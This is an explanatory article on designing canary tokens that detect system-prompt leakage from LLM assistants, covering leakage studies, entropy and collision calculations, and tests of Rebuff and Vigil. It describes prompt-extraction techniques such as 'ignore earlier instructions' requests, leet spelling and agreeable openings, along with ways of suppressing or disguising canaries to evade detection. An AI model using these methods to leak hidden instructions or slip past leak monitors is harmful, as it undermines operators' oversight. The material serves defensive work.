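# Canary tokens for detecting prompt leakage: how to design and generate them

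## What is a canary token, and how does it reveal a leaked prompt?

A canary token is a string of characters that someone plants in a private text so that, if the string appears anywhere else, they know the text has leaked. Here the private text is the prompt that an operator gives to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) before a user types anything. Users often get the model to repeat this prompt. The operator can detect this by planting a canary in the prompt and running a program that searches each reply for it.

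### The hidden text and how it leaks

The main hidden text is the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. The software places it before the user's message and normally keeps it out of sight. It sets the assistant's role, its rules and the tools it may call. A hobbyist in Iceland got the most popular chatbots to disclose their system prompts, which ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on the *Washington Post*.

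Besides the system prompt, the model reads the conversation so far, the user's message, retrieved content and the output of tools (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*). Everything the model reads for one reply is called the context. The retrieved content comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages in a document store and adds them to the context before the model answers. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that all of this reaches the model as one stream of text, and the model has to infer which parts outrank which. If it infers wrongly, it can follow a user's "repeat the text above" instead of the operator's "never reveal this".

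Prompt leakage is the disclosure of hidden context in a model's output. Nayan and colleagues count a disclosure of the system prompt as leakage whether it is verbatim, nearly verbatim or only equivalent in meaning, and whether it takes one question or several. A canary token can miss some of these leaks because it is a planted string that only reveals copying, and an accurate paraphrase may not include it.

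Prompt leaks are common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent extraction requests to 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. Between 81 and 93.5 per cent of the applications on each platform revealed their system prompt. Because the researchers could not look up the true prompts, they asked developers for confirmation where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least 7 of 10 repeated attempts gave consistent content and two reviewers agreed. About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had an instruction in the prompt against disclosing it. These cases show that such an instruction cannot be relied on to prevent leaks, but the 52 per cent figure does not measure how much one helps, since nobody saw the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

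The most obvious loss to an operator is the work that went into the prompt. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) points out that anyone who has the instructions can replicate the application, and every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined disclosed the task description and operating rules a copyist would need. A leak can also expose business rules. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of the main software risks, gives the example in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a loan ceiling of $10,000. An attacker can learn from these figures which controls to try to bypass. Leaked prompts can also help attackers plan further attacks, since 5.1 per cent of those in the study by Yang and colleagues exposed workflow details such as the names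 and parameters of tools.

Even with a canary token, a system prompt is the wrong place for real secrets. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6 per cent of the leaked prompts, including API keys, the passwords with which one program identifies itself to another. One popular travel planner had its key to a map service in the prompt. OWASP advises operators to keep credentials out of the prompt, to treat it neither as a secret nor as a security control, and to enforce limits in software outside the model. So a bank's daily limit, for example, must hold even if every customer has read it. An experiment by Serpa and colleagues supports this advice. They gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it, and an AI agent directed by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them, about 82 per cent. A model was counted if it revealed the code even once, so the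 figure shows how many models can fail, not how often each one does.

### Where the word comes from

"Token" has two meanings in this subject. For people who build language models, a token is a unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word, and "model token" makes that meaning clear. In "canary token", the word means a sign or marker, and saying just "canary" avoids confusion. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a canary can span several model tokens. The model then has to write them one after another without a mistake.

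The term "canary" comes from mining, where the bird's collapse warned of bad air. Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998), in *StackGuard*, brought it into computer security as a defence against buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow attack, an overlong input runs past the memory set aside for it and overwrites the return address, which tells the program where to continue when the current function ends. StackGuard puts a "canary word" next to that address. The attacker can only write bytes in sequence, so reaching the address means overwriting the canary. The program checks the canary before it jumps to the address, and stops if the word has changed. Cowan and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might skip over the canary, or guess its value and write it back. To counter guessing, they chose the values at random each time the program starts.

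Honeytokens, which detect unauthorised access or copying, come from a separate line of work. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed them on a security mailing list in February 2003 as pieces of information that should never move across a network, so that any movement indicates a problem. Spitzner (2003), in *Re: RES: Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied the same day with the example of a worthless document that has a tempting title and contains a "tracking number", 14A8478bG98734T90AAZ, unique enough to make false alarms rare. Later that year Symantec (2003) published a fuller account, which included a fake hospital record for "John F. Kennedy" that no staff member has reason to open.

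Machine-learning researchers use canaries to detect something else again, namely what a model has memorised from its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a training set and then ranked it against every other number that could have filled the gap, by how likely the trained model found each. Their measure is called exposure:

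exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

The planted number ranked first among the billion possible nine-digit strings, which gives it an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. Researchers still use this method, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). Canaries can also serve as labels, as *Reasons to care about canary strings* recounts: the makers of the BIG-bench test collection put a fixed hexadecimal string in its files so that developers could filter them out of training data. Both uses concern text from a model's training, whereas a canary in a prompt concerns text in the model's current context.

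By May 2023, the idea had been applied to prompts. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023), which introduced an open-source tool of the same name, defines a canary word as a unique word or phrase in the prompt that should never appear in the output. The name comes from StackGuard, which detects an attack by checking whether a canary on the stack has changed. A prompt canary works more like a honeytoken, because it reveals a leak when it appears outside the prompt.

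### One leak caught, one missed

Suppose a bank runs a customer support assistant. Its system prompt is 3,000 characters, or around 500 words, and covers the assistant's manner, the transfer limits and the cases it must hand over to an employee. At a busy hour, 100,000 sessions are live. The bank's software adds a different canary to the rules in each session's prompt, in a line such as "Prompt ID: K7QMX2VD9RHTW4PN", and records which session received which string.

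A customer asks the assistant to repeat everything above the first message, word for word. The model copies the rules, including the ID line. The checker, the program that searches the model's output for the canary, finds the sixteen characters. The bank now knows that a reply contained hidden text and, since no other session has that string, which conversation to examine. If the rules later appear on a public website with the line intact, the bank can still use the string to trace them to the same conversation.

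Another customer asks the assistant to explain in French, in its own words, which limits it has to follow. The reply describes the transfer limits and the hand-over cases quite accurately. This is also a leak under Nayan and colleagues' definition, but the French summary leaves out the meaningless ID, so the checker finds nothing and the bank's log looks the same as it would after a harmless question.

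*PromptKeeper* (2024), a paper on protecting system prompts, says that leakage "is not binary". A canary check still returns only yes or no, and it wrongly returns no for the French summary. The bank could instead compare each reply with the hidden text and flag close matches, but Xie and colleagues describe two problems with this approach in RAG systems. Matching characters fails when the output is in altered form, and matching meaning flags legitimate answers because they draw on the same passages as a leak does. A canary avoids the second problem because a legitimate answer about transfer limits doesn't need to include it, but it can still miss a leak in altered form.

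### What has to go right

An alarm depends on four successive steps, and each step has its own requirements for the canary and the software around it.

1. The canary is in the context. If some sessions bypass the template, or a retrieved document enters without a canary, text can leak unmarked. The software has to mark every text worth guarding, and the string has to be unique, or the alarm will not point to one session.
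2. The model repeats the canary when it leaks the surrounding text. The share of real leaks in which the canary appears in the output is the emission rate. It drops if the user extracts only a distant part of the prompt, if the model garbles the string, or if the user asks for everything except the odd-looking code. That last manoeuvre is suppression. So the canary should be easy to copy, close to the text it guards and hard to leave out. It should also be hard to guess, since a user who knows the string can name it as the thing to omit.
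3. The canary survives any alteration. A user can ask for the prompt backwards or with a hyphen after every letter, and a plain text search will then miss a canary that is there in full. This is disguise, and it calls for a string that remains identifiable after the likelier transformations.
4. The checker recognises the canary. It needs to know which string belongs to the session, and it works best with a fixed length and a small set of characters, so that it can spot the string, or a damaged copy, without judging the meaning of the reply.

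The chance that a real leak triggers an alarm is q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄, where q₁ is the chance that the first link holds, and q₂, q₃ and q₄ are the chances that each later link holds given that the earlier ones did. If each of these chances is 0.9, the chance of an alarm is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of leaks go undetected. A perfect checker would raise the chance of an alarm only to 0.73, because it cannot find a canary that the model never wrote.

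Ordinary traffic, which vastly outnumbers leaks, creates two more requirements. First, harmless replies must not trigger the check. The share that do is the false alarm rate, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If each of the bank's 100,000 sessions produces ten harmless replies, a rate of one in 10,000 means a hundred false alarms. The canary must also be hard to guess, because a user who can predict it can type it in and ask the model to repeat it, which triggers the check without a leak. Second, the canary must not disturb the model's work. Pienaar and Anver require that it leave the application's existing logic unaffected, and a careless label is enough to break that rule. If the bank had written "reference number" instead of "Prompt ID", the model might offer the string to a customer who wants a reference for a complaint. This would give the customer a useless number and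 trigger a false alarm at the bank.

### Detection and prevention

A canary on its own detects a leak but does not prevent it. StackGuard could also stop an attack because the program checked the canary before it jumped to the return address. Many assistants send a reply to the user piece by piece while the model is still writing, so a checker that searches the finished text finds the canary only after the user has read the leaked prompt.

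To stop the leak, the bank has to hold text back until the checker has searched it. CanaryRAG, a defence for RAG systems by Xie and colleagues, releases each stretch of a reply only after searching it together with the next one, since a canary can straddle the boundary. It halts the reply at the first find, but this protects only the text it hasn't yet released. If the bank's canary stood at the very end of the prompt, a word-for-word leak could deliver more than 2,900 characters of rules before the checker reached the canary. Holding back the whole reply until it has been searched prevents this, but makes every customer wait.

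Hidden text can also leak through a channel that no checker monitors. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Скандальный слив кода*, citing *Wired*, that an analyst had found 102 blocks of instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of about 80 public help pages. They included orders not to refer users to any data protection authority. WhatsApp's spokesman blamed a technical error, since corrected. Searching the chatbot's replies could not have caught this leak, because the text never appeared in a reply. Session canaries would not have marked the text either, because the software adds them only when a conversation begins. The operator would have needed to put a canary in the stored text and search its own public pages for it.

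## How long and how random must a canary be?

When the checker finds a canary in a reply, a leak is only one possible explanation. The same characters may have appeared in harmless text by coincidence. Another session may have received the same string, so the leak is real but the bank's records match it to two customers. Or a user may have guessed the canary and typed it in. A longer random string reduces these risks by different amounts, so the right length depends on how many canaries are in use and what the operator does with an alarm.

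All the calculations start from the canary's entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a string is. If a generator picks evenly among 2ᵇ possible strings, each one has b bits. For L characters picked independently from an alphabet of A characters,

b = L × log₂ A

A hexadecimal character has sixteen possible values, 0 to 9 and a to f, so each one chosen at random adds four bits of entropy. Canaries of 8, 16 and 32 random hexadecimal characters therefore have 32, 64 and 128 bits, or about 4.3 billion, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the bank's software picks each character of its sixteen-character IDs at random from a set of 32 letters and digits, the IDs have 80 bits. A fixed beginning such as "BANK-CANARY-" adds no entropy because it is the same in every canary.

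### Coincidences in harmless text

Bank customers seldom see hexadecimal strings, but programmers see them all day. The version-control program Git, for example, labels every saved change with a hash, a fingerprint that it computes from the content and usually writes as 40 hexadecimal characters. Suppose that a coding assistant has 100,000 live sessions, each with its own canary, and that its replies contain a million of these hashes a day. An eight-character canary can match a hash at 33 places, since it can begin at any character from the first to the 33rd. For h hashes, k canaries and a canary of L characters, the expected number of chance matches is

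expected matches = h × (41 − L) × k ÷ 2ᵇ

With eight characters, a checker that searches every reply for all 100,000 canaries will raise about 770 false alarms a day. If it searches each reply only for that session's own canary, k is 1 and it will raise about 0.008 a day, or one every four months. With sixteen characters, even searching for all the canaries will raise about one false alarm every 20,000 years.

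The formula works even though hashes aren't random, because the canary is chosen at random. Its chance of matching any given eight characters in a hash is 1 in 2³². But the formula gives an average, and a single coincidence can cause many false alarms. If a canary happens to match part of a hash that appears in a thousand replies, the operator gets a thousand alarms.

The easiest remedy for a short canary is thus to search only for the session's own string, but an operator can have good reasons to search for every canary it has issued. A faulty cache might serve one customer a reply meant for another, including that other customer's canary. A page on the public web belongs to no session, so a web search has to cover all the canaries. A service that issues a million canaries a day has 365 million after a year. If it searches a billion 40-character hashes on public pages for any of them, it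 should expect about 0.5 chance matches with 16-character (64-bit) canaries and about 10⁻²⁰ with 32-character ones. A person could probably dismiss such a match by looking at the page, since a hash in a list of software changes doesn't look much like a leaked prompt. Still, 64 bits are no longer plenty for this kind of search, and a checker that also accepts damaged copies needs even more because it has more strings to match.

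### Two sessions with the same canary

Equal canaries are more common than most people would guess, because every canary can coincide with every other. Among k canaries there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is equal with a chance of 1 in 2ᵇ:

expected equal pairs = k(k − 1) ÷ 2 ÷ 2ᵇ

There are almost 5 billion possible pairs among 100,000 canaries. With 32 random bits per canary, the expected number of matching pairs is about 1.2, and the chance of at least one match is around 69 per cent. With 64 bits, that chance falls to about 3 in 10 billion.

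How much a duplicate canary matters depends on its consequences. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9562*, the standard for 128-bit identifiers called UUIDs, contrasts a duplicate log entry that spoils some statistics with a duplicate key that sends an aeroplane on the wrong course. Two sessions with the same canary are usually closer to the log entry, since an investigator can read both conversations and see which one contains the leak. But if the bank's software automatically suspends the account behind an alarm, an innocent customer may lose access.

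Adding eight characters to each canary is a simpler way to avoid duplicates than comparing each new canary with the live ones and drawing again if it matches. Comparison works on a single server, but across many servers it requires a central register. The IETF warns that such a register can become a bottleneck and advises against using one for UUIDs.

For tracing old leaks, the required length again depends on the number of canaries in the archive. At a million new canaries a day, sixteen-character canaries give about 0.004 expected equal pairs after one year and about 0.4 after ten. Eight-character canaries give about 15 million after one year.

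### What a guesser can do

To test a guess, a user has to get the string into a reply, which can be as easy as asking the model to repeat it. One reply can test thousands of guesses because they can overlap. In 4,000 hexadecimal characters, a new eight-character string begins at every character except the last seven, which makes 3,993 guesses. For g different guesses and k canaries that the checker looks for, the chance of a hit is roughly

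chance of a hit ≈ g × k ÷ 2ᵇ

as long as the answer is well below 1. If the checker looks for all 100,000 live canaries and they have eight characters, a single reply of this kind has a chance of about 9 per cent of hitting one. If the checker looks only for the session's own canary, the chance is about one in a million.

These are the results for 100,000 live canaries and a million hashes a day:

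| Canary | Chance matches a day, searching for all canaries | Chance matches a day, searching for the session's own | Expected equal pairs | Chance that one 4,000-character reply hits any live canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters, 32 bits | 770 | 0.008 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 16 characters, 64 bits | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 32 characters, 128 bits | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻³² | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 × 10⁻³⁰ |

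A canary needs far fewer bits than a password. Someone with a stolen password database can often try billions of guesses a second on their own computer, but someone guessing canaries has to wait for the model to write out each guess. Even a million replies a day for a year, each containing 4,000 characters of guesses, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of matching any of 100,000 sixteen-character canaries.

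A user who is guessing the canary also has to find out that a guess was right. A checker that only writes to a log doesn't reveal this, but one that halts the reply shows the user that the canary is somewhere in the list of guesses. The user can then test half the list, then half of what remains, and so on, narrowing 3,993 guesses to one in twelve more replies. An operator can prevent this by changing the session's canary after the first alarm.

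Someone who knows a canary can most easily use it to set off false alarms. Doing this in their own session achieves little, because the bank will open the conversation and see that the user typed the string. But if every session has the same canary, they could put it on a web page or in a document that other people's assistants are likely to quote. Innocent customers would then set off the alarm, and after a few hundred false alarms the bank's staff might stop reading the alerts.

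A canary that is too short can also lead the bank to blame the wrong customer. Suppose a customer who wants to publish the bank's rules without being traced replaces the ID with random characters. If the bank uses eight-character hexadecimal IDs and has issued 365 million of them, the made-up ID has about an 8 per cent chance of matching another customer's session. With sixteen characters the chance is about 2 in 100 billion, so the bank would find no match and could conclude that somebody had altered the line.

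Finally, a user who knows the exact string can ask the model for everything except that string. A longer canary offers little protection, because the user can extract the prompt once, set off the alarm, read the canary in the reply and name it in the next request. A checker that holds back the whole reply prevents the user from reading the canary, and a fresh canary for each session makes a known one useless in other sessions. Neither measure stops a user who doesn't know the canary from asking the model to skip anything that looks like a code.

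### Does a canary have to be secret?

Xie and colleagues write that the canaries in CanaryRAG are "not required to be secret", and they allow for an attacker who knows the strings in use. In their view, a canary works because it has no meaning. A model answering an ordinary question would not normally output a random string from the retrieved passages, because the string is irrelevant to the answer, whereas a model copying the passages will output it along with everything else. This is true whether or not the user knows the string.

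This argument covers ordinary users and users who copy everything, but not users who leave the canary out or disguise it. For those users, CanaryRAG adds a second check. While one model answers the user, another receives the same request plus an instruction to reproduce the canaries. If too few come back, CanaryRAG treats this as a sign that something in the request is suppressing or disguising them, and raises an alarm.

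The tests of CanaryRAG used a medical question-answering system built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. With both lines of defence, CanaryRAG detected 94.1 per cent of attacks that combined suppression with a delayed request for the hidden text, and 95.6 per cent of those that combined disguise with a delayed request. Without the second line, it detected 51.8 and 23.4 per cent. The claim that canaries needn't be secret therefore relies on this second line of defence, which most canary checks lack.

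The experiment also does not show how much an attacker gains by knowing the string. Xie and colleagues' example of suppression is an instruction to avoid special tokens or bracketed markers, which anyone can write without having seen the canary. They measured their false alarm rates, at most 0.15 per cent, on ordinary questions, so the rates do not cover people who type a known canary on purpose.

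Secrecy matters little if an alarm only stops the current reply and a second test catches leaks that omit the canary. A user who types a known canary into such a system only interrupts their own conversation. Secrecy matters much more if the plain text search is the only defence, if many sessions share a canary, or if the bank uses the canary to decide whose account to suspend. The canary has to be random even in the first case, because coincidences and duplicates occur whether or not anyone is trying to guess it.

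### Where the randomness comes from

The formulas assume that all 2ᵇ strings are equally likely and that nobody can predict the next one. Looking at a string can't establish this. A program that numbers its sessions and turns each number into 32 hexadecimal characters with a public hash function produces canaries that look perfectly random. Yet anyone who knows the method can compute the canary for session 48,213, and if there are a million sessions it has at most 20 bits of entropy rather than 128. The same goes for two kinds of UUID, versions 3 and 5, which programs compute from a name so that the same name always gives the same UUID. (A generator can safely derive canaries from session numbers if a secret key goes into the calculation.)

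Ordinary random number generators have a similar weakness. They start from an internal state and apply a fixed rule to produce each number, so anyone who works out the state can compute all the numbers that follow. If the program sets the initial state from the clock, to the nearest millisecond, an attacker who knows the minute it started has only 60,000 states to try, which is about 16 bits of randomness. With a cryptographic generator, nobody can feasibly predict the next output, however many earlier outputs they have seen.

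*Cracking Phobos UUID* describes an attack on the standard library of the programming language D, which at the time made random UUIDs with a generator that wasn't cryptographic. After collecting 156 UUIDs, an attacker could guess the next one in at most 8,192 (2¹³) attempts, so strings that appeared to have more than 120 bits of entropy had only 13 against this attacker. The same attack could work on canaries if the application also uses the generator for request numbers or session cookies, which users can see. The attacker could then collect the samples from those, instead of leaking 156 prompts and setting off 156 alarms.

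Python's `secrets` module provides suitable randomness from the most secure source that the operating system offers. Its developers recommend it over the default `random` module, which is meant for modelling and simulation. The call `secrets.token_hex(8)` returns a sixteen-character canary, because the argument is the number of bytes and each byte becomes two hexadecimal characters. It's best to specify the number, because the default can change in any release, even a maintenance release, and a checker that expects a fixed length would then miss every new canary.

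In 2015, Python's developers considered 32 bytes (256 bits) sufficient for typical uses of the `secrets` module, such as password resets, where a correct guess can open an account. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether private examples leak from a model's context, uses canaries of this length, with the random bytes written as 64 hexadecimal characters. For a prompt canary, the extra length brings almost no benefit and makes an intact copy less likely, because the model must get every character right. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of error at each character, it would copy 98 per cent of 16-character canaries intact, but only 94 per cent of 64-character ones.

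Many programmers will use a UUID instead, since almost every language can generate one. A version 4 UUID has 122 random bits, and the other six are fixed to show the format. That is plenty if the random bits come from a cryptographic generator. The IETF recommends such a generator but doesn't require it, so a library like the one in the D programming language can follow the standard and still produce predictable UUIDs. The IETF also warns developers not to assume that UUIDs are hard to guess, and forbids using them as keys that grant access to whoever holds them.

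A version 7 UUID is riskier because its first 48 bits are the time in milliseconds. Its first eight hexadecimal characters change only about every 66 seconds. If a programmer shortens the UUID to those eight characters, the default canary length in some ready-made tools, sessions that begin in the same minute can receive the same canary. Even the first sixteen characters contain at most twelve random bits, or 4,096 possibilities for each millisecond. The IETF recommends version 7 over versions 1 and 6, which also contain the time, so a programmer may well be using it already, but for anything to do with security the IETF recommends version 4.

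A good generator can also produce duplicate canaries when the operating system copies a running program, which web servers often rely on to handle more traffic. Unless the software reseeds the generator with fresh randomness in each copy, as the IETF advises, both copies continue from the same state and can issue the same sequence of canaries. The formula for equal pairs doesn't cover this failure, and a longer canary doesn't prevent it.

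### Canaries written by a language model

A canary made up by a language model may be much less random than it looks. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security firm Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. All 50 began with a letter, usually a capital G, and the next character was almost always 7. No password contained the same character twice, which may make them look more random to a person but would hardly ever happen in 50 truly random passwords.

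Irregular then estimated the entropy of these passwords. When the options aren't equally likely, each one contributes according to its probability p:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If each character were chosen uniformly at random from the 70 letters, digits and symbols, it would have 6.13 bits of entropy, and a sixteen-character password would have about 98. From the frequencies in the sample, the researchers calculated 2.08 bits for the first character and about 27 for the whole password.

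Even a figure of 27 bits overstates how safe these passwords are. A random 27-bit string has about 134 million possible values, so a first guess would almost certainly be wrong. But someone who first tried Claude's most common password would have been right 18 times out of 50. If an operator asked the model for 100,000 canaries in separate conversations and it behaved as it did in the test, about 36,000 of them would be identical.

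For GPT-5.2, Irregular measured entropy more directly, using the probabilities that OpenAI's interface can report for the main alternatives at each step. The researchers added up the entropy along one twenty-character password and got about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 if all characters had been equally likely at each position. At one position, the digit 2 had a probability of 99.7 per cent. A 20-bit string has about a million possible values. A 4,000-character reply fits some 190 twenty-character guesses, so an attacker who could list the values would need around 5,500 replies to try them all.

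Neither estimate is a general figure for language models, because the two come from different models and methods, and the second comes from a single password. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* nevertheless presents the 27 bits as a general figure. Irregular did not test hexadecimal canaries, but the cause it identifies would affect them too, since a language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next, while a random generator has to make all strings equally likely.

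Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely model tokens more likely to be chosen, didn't solve the problem. The tests used 0.7. At 1.0, the highest value Claude allows, the most common password still appeared in two of ten attempts, and at 0 it appeared in all ten.

A canary written by a language model can also cause false alarms in a chatbot. If the same model answers customers, it might generate the same string again when someone asks for a password. The checker would then report a leak even though the model hadn't copied the string from its prompt.

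A developer may not know that a model chose the string. Irregular found that coding agents sometimes made up passwords themselves when they could have called a proper generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but tended to invent one when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular also found an invented access key in agent-written code, with letters and digits suspiciously alternating. A developer who asks an agent to add a canary to a prompt should therefore check that the code calls a cryptographic generator each time it needs a string, rather than using a fixed one that the agent wrote into the file.

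### Canaries that the model already knows

Even a canary with 128 bits of randomness can be useless if someone has published it. Anyone who finds it can type it or ask the model to leave it out. Less obviously, the model may have learned the string in training and can then output it without copying it from the prompt.

This has happened to the markers that researchers put in benchmarks, the test collections for language models. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have reproduced the marker from BIG-bench: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Gemini 3 can reproduce it reliably. Not every developer filters training data by this marker. Google looks for the text of the benchmark questions instead, so a page that contains only the marker can remain in its training data.

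A model that reproduces a benchmark's marker has probably memorised part of its training data, and the survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes this as a strong sign of memorisation. If an operator put the same marker in a system prompt, a reply containing it could come from the prompt or from training, and the checker couldn't tell which.

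*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a version of this problem. Its marker appears on every item of a private set of questions, and the researchers reason that a model that reproduces the marker must have learned it from a leaked copy. But the marker is also in the project's public code repository, where a model could have learned it without any leak of the private questions. An operator creates the same uncertainty by storing a prompt template with a fixed canary in a public repository, or by copying the example string from a tool's instructions.

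Models have had many chances to learn the BIG-bench marker because it appears in many files and blog posts. A string from one leaked prompt would be much rarer, but a model might still memorise it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* tested fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, and found that planted strings that appeared only a few times but very late in training could leave a stronger trace than strings that appeared far more often earlier on. The experiments don't show how often a model learns a string from a single web page. They are more relevant to an operator who fine-tunes a model on records of past conversations. If those records include the system prompts, the old canaries become training data at the very last stage, so the operator should remove them first. An operator who also issues a fresh canary for each session won't mistake a memorised old one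 for a leak of the current prompt, provided the checker looks only for the current string.

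## Will the model repeat the canary when it leaks the prompt?

The model may leak the prompt without repeating the canary, so even a perfectly random canary can fail. When Gakh and Bahsi ran 11,000 leak attempts against an assistant, the canary checks in two open-source tools, Rebuff and Vigil, caught almost none of them, because the canaries, though random enough, hardly ever appeared in the replies. The way the two tools wrap and place the canaries may be part of the reason.

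### How Rebuff and Vigil build their canaries

Rebuff and Vigil both scan the traffic to and from a language model for attacks, and the canary check is one of several scans. Rebuff's developers call it a prototype, and Vigil's developer recommends it only for experiments and research.

The two canary checks work in almost the same way. A developer passes the prompt to a function, which generates a random hexadecimal string, wraps it in special marks and puts the result in front of the system prompt. When the reply arrives, a second function searches it for the string. Vigil's canaries have 16 characters by default (64 bits) and Rebuff's have 8 (32 bits). With the sample string from Vigil's documentation, a protected prompt begins with the line

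`<-@!-- 1cbbe75d8cf4a0ce --@!->`

whereas a prompt from Rebuff begins with something like

`<!-- 1cbbe75d -->`

Rebuff's marks are HTML comment marks, so a browser doesn't display anything between them. Vigil's marks look similar but don't belong to any common language. Developers can change the marks in both tools. Vigil also has a second mode, for a different kind of attack, in which the canary has to appear in every reply.

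If the check finds the canary, both tools can add the user's message to a database of known attacks so that they detect similar messages in future. A false alarm can therefore add a harmless question to the database, and the tool may then flag other customers who ask something similar.

The published examples provide little evidence about whether the check catches leaks. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, has a Rebuff example in which an assistant turns questions into database queries. The attacker asks for a value equal to "the hex token provided above". If this works, the model can find and copy the string when asked for it, but it may still leave the string out when asked for its instructions. Rebuff's documentation uses a more realistic request, to print all previous instructions. However, the sample code puts the model's name where the reply should be,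 so a developer who copies it unchanged will search the text "gpt-3.5-turbo" for the canary and never detect a leak.

### The experiment by Gakh and Bahsi

Gakh and Bahsi attacked an assistant they had built from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The assistant could list documents, read them, answer questions about them and save messages. Its system prompt was only a few lines long and mostly described these abilities.

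The researchers used five techniques to extract the prompt. They asked for it plainly, told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or put a long string of repeated characters before the request. They also told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Absolutely sure!", or wrote the request in "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Combinations of these techniques brought the number of attack classes to 11. For each class, they collected 1,000 requests that had leaked the prompt in a trial. They also wrote 1,000 harmless prompts.

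With its default settings, Vigil's canary check had a detection rate of 0.00 in every class, and Rebuff's reached 0.01 at most. Gakh and Bahsi report that the replies contained the system instructions but not the canary. They then moved Vigil's canary into the system prompt, between the second and third sentences, and the rate was still 0.00.

With an extra line at the end of the system prompt, Rebuff's detection rate rose to between 0.41 and 0.94, depending on the class, and averaged 0.72. The line began "You have a secret:", followed by the canary and an instruction to include it only if someone asked for this text or for the model's instructions.

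An earlier version of the experiment helps to interpret this result. Gakh (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*, his master's thesis, tested the same two tools on GPT-3.5 with 5,081 leak requests in eight of the same classes. There he moved Rebuff's canary into the system prompt without adding an explanation. The table shows the detection rates for Rebuff:

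| Leak request | Default (2025) | Canary moved inside the prompt (2024) | Explanatory line added (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Leet | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Repeated characters | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Agreeable opening | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| "Ignore" | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| "Ignore", repeated characters | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| "Ignore", leet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
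| "Ignore", leet, repeated characters | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Agreeable opening, "ignore" | 0.01 | not tested | 0.94 |
| Agreeable opening, "ignore", leet | 0.01 | not tested | 0.77 |
| All four additions | 0.01 | not tested | 0.79 |

In the 2024 thesis, moving the canary was enough to catch about half of the attempts. In the 2025 paper, Gakh and Bahsi call this change "very ineffective" and give no figures for it. They may be describing the same result rather than contradicting the thesis, because Gakh used almost the same words in 2024 about the results in the table.

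If so, the explanatory line helped less than the 2025 paper suggests. Adding it also moved the canary away from the start of the prompt, and that move alone may account for much of the improvement. On plain requests, the line made no visible difference (0.41 against 0.43). It seems to have helped most when a request combined "ignore" with leet spelling. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of requests, and the thesis had only 60 requests in the leet class.

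Plain requests were also the hardest to catch, even with the explanatory line. The detection rate was 0.41, so about six in ten of these attempts would go unnoticed. This matters to an operator such as the bank because a curious customer is more likely to ask plainly than to combine four techniques.

The detection rates only approximate emission rates, which are calculated only over real leaks. Each request had leaked the prompt once in a trial, but GPT-3.5 doesn't always give the same reply, and Gakh warns that his results may not be fully reproducible for this reason. If a fifth of the plain requests failed to leak the prompt the second time, a detection rate of 0.41 would correspond to an emission rate of about 0.51. The detection rate can also be too high, because a reply that contained the canary and nothing else from the prompt would still count as a detection.

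### What the explanatory line costs

The explanatory line orders the model to output the canary when someone asks for its instructions, so the canary may appear because the model recognised the request, not only because it copied the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi acknowledge this when they write that the check "often identifies an intent of leaking system instructions". A reply that contains the canary but none of the rules could therefore set off an alarm. The order also doesn't clearly cover leaks that look like ordinary questions. A bank customer might type the first half of a rule and ask the model to finish the sentence, and the model would have no particular reason to add the canary.

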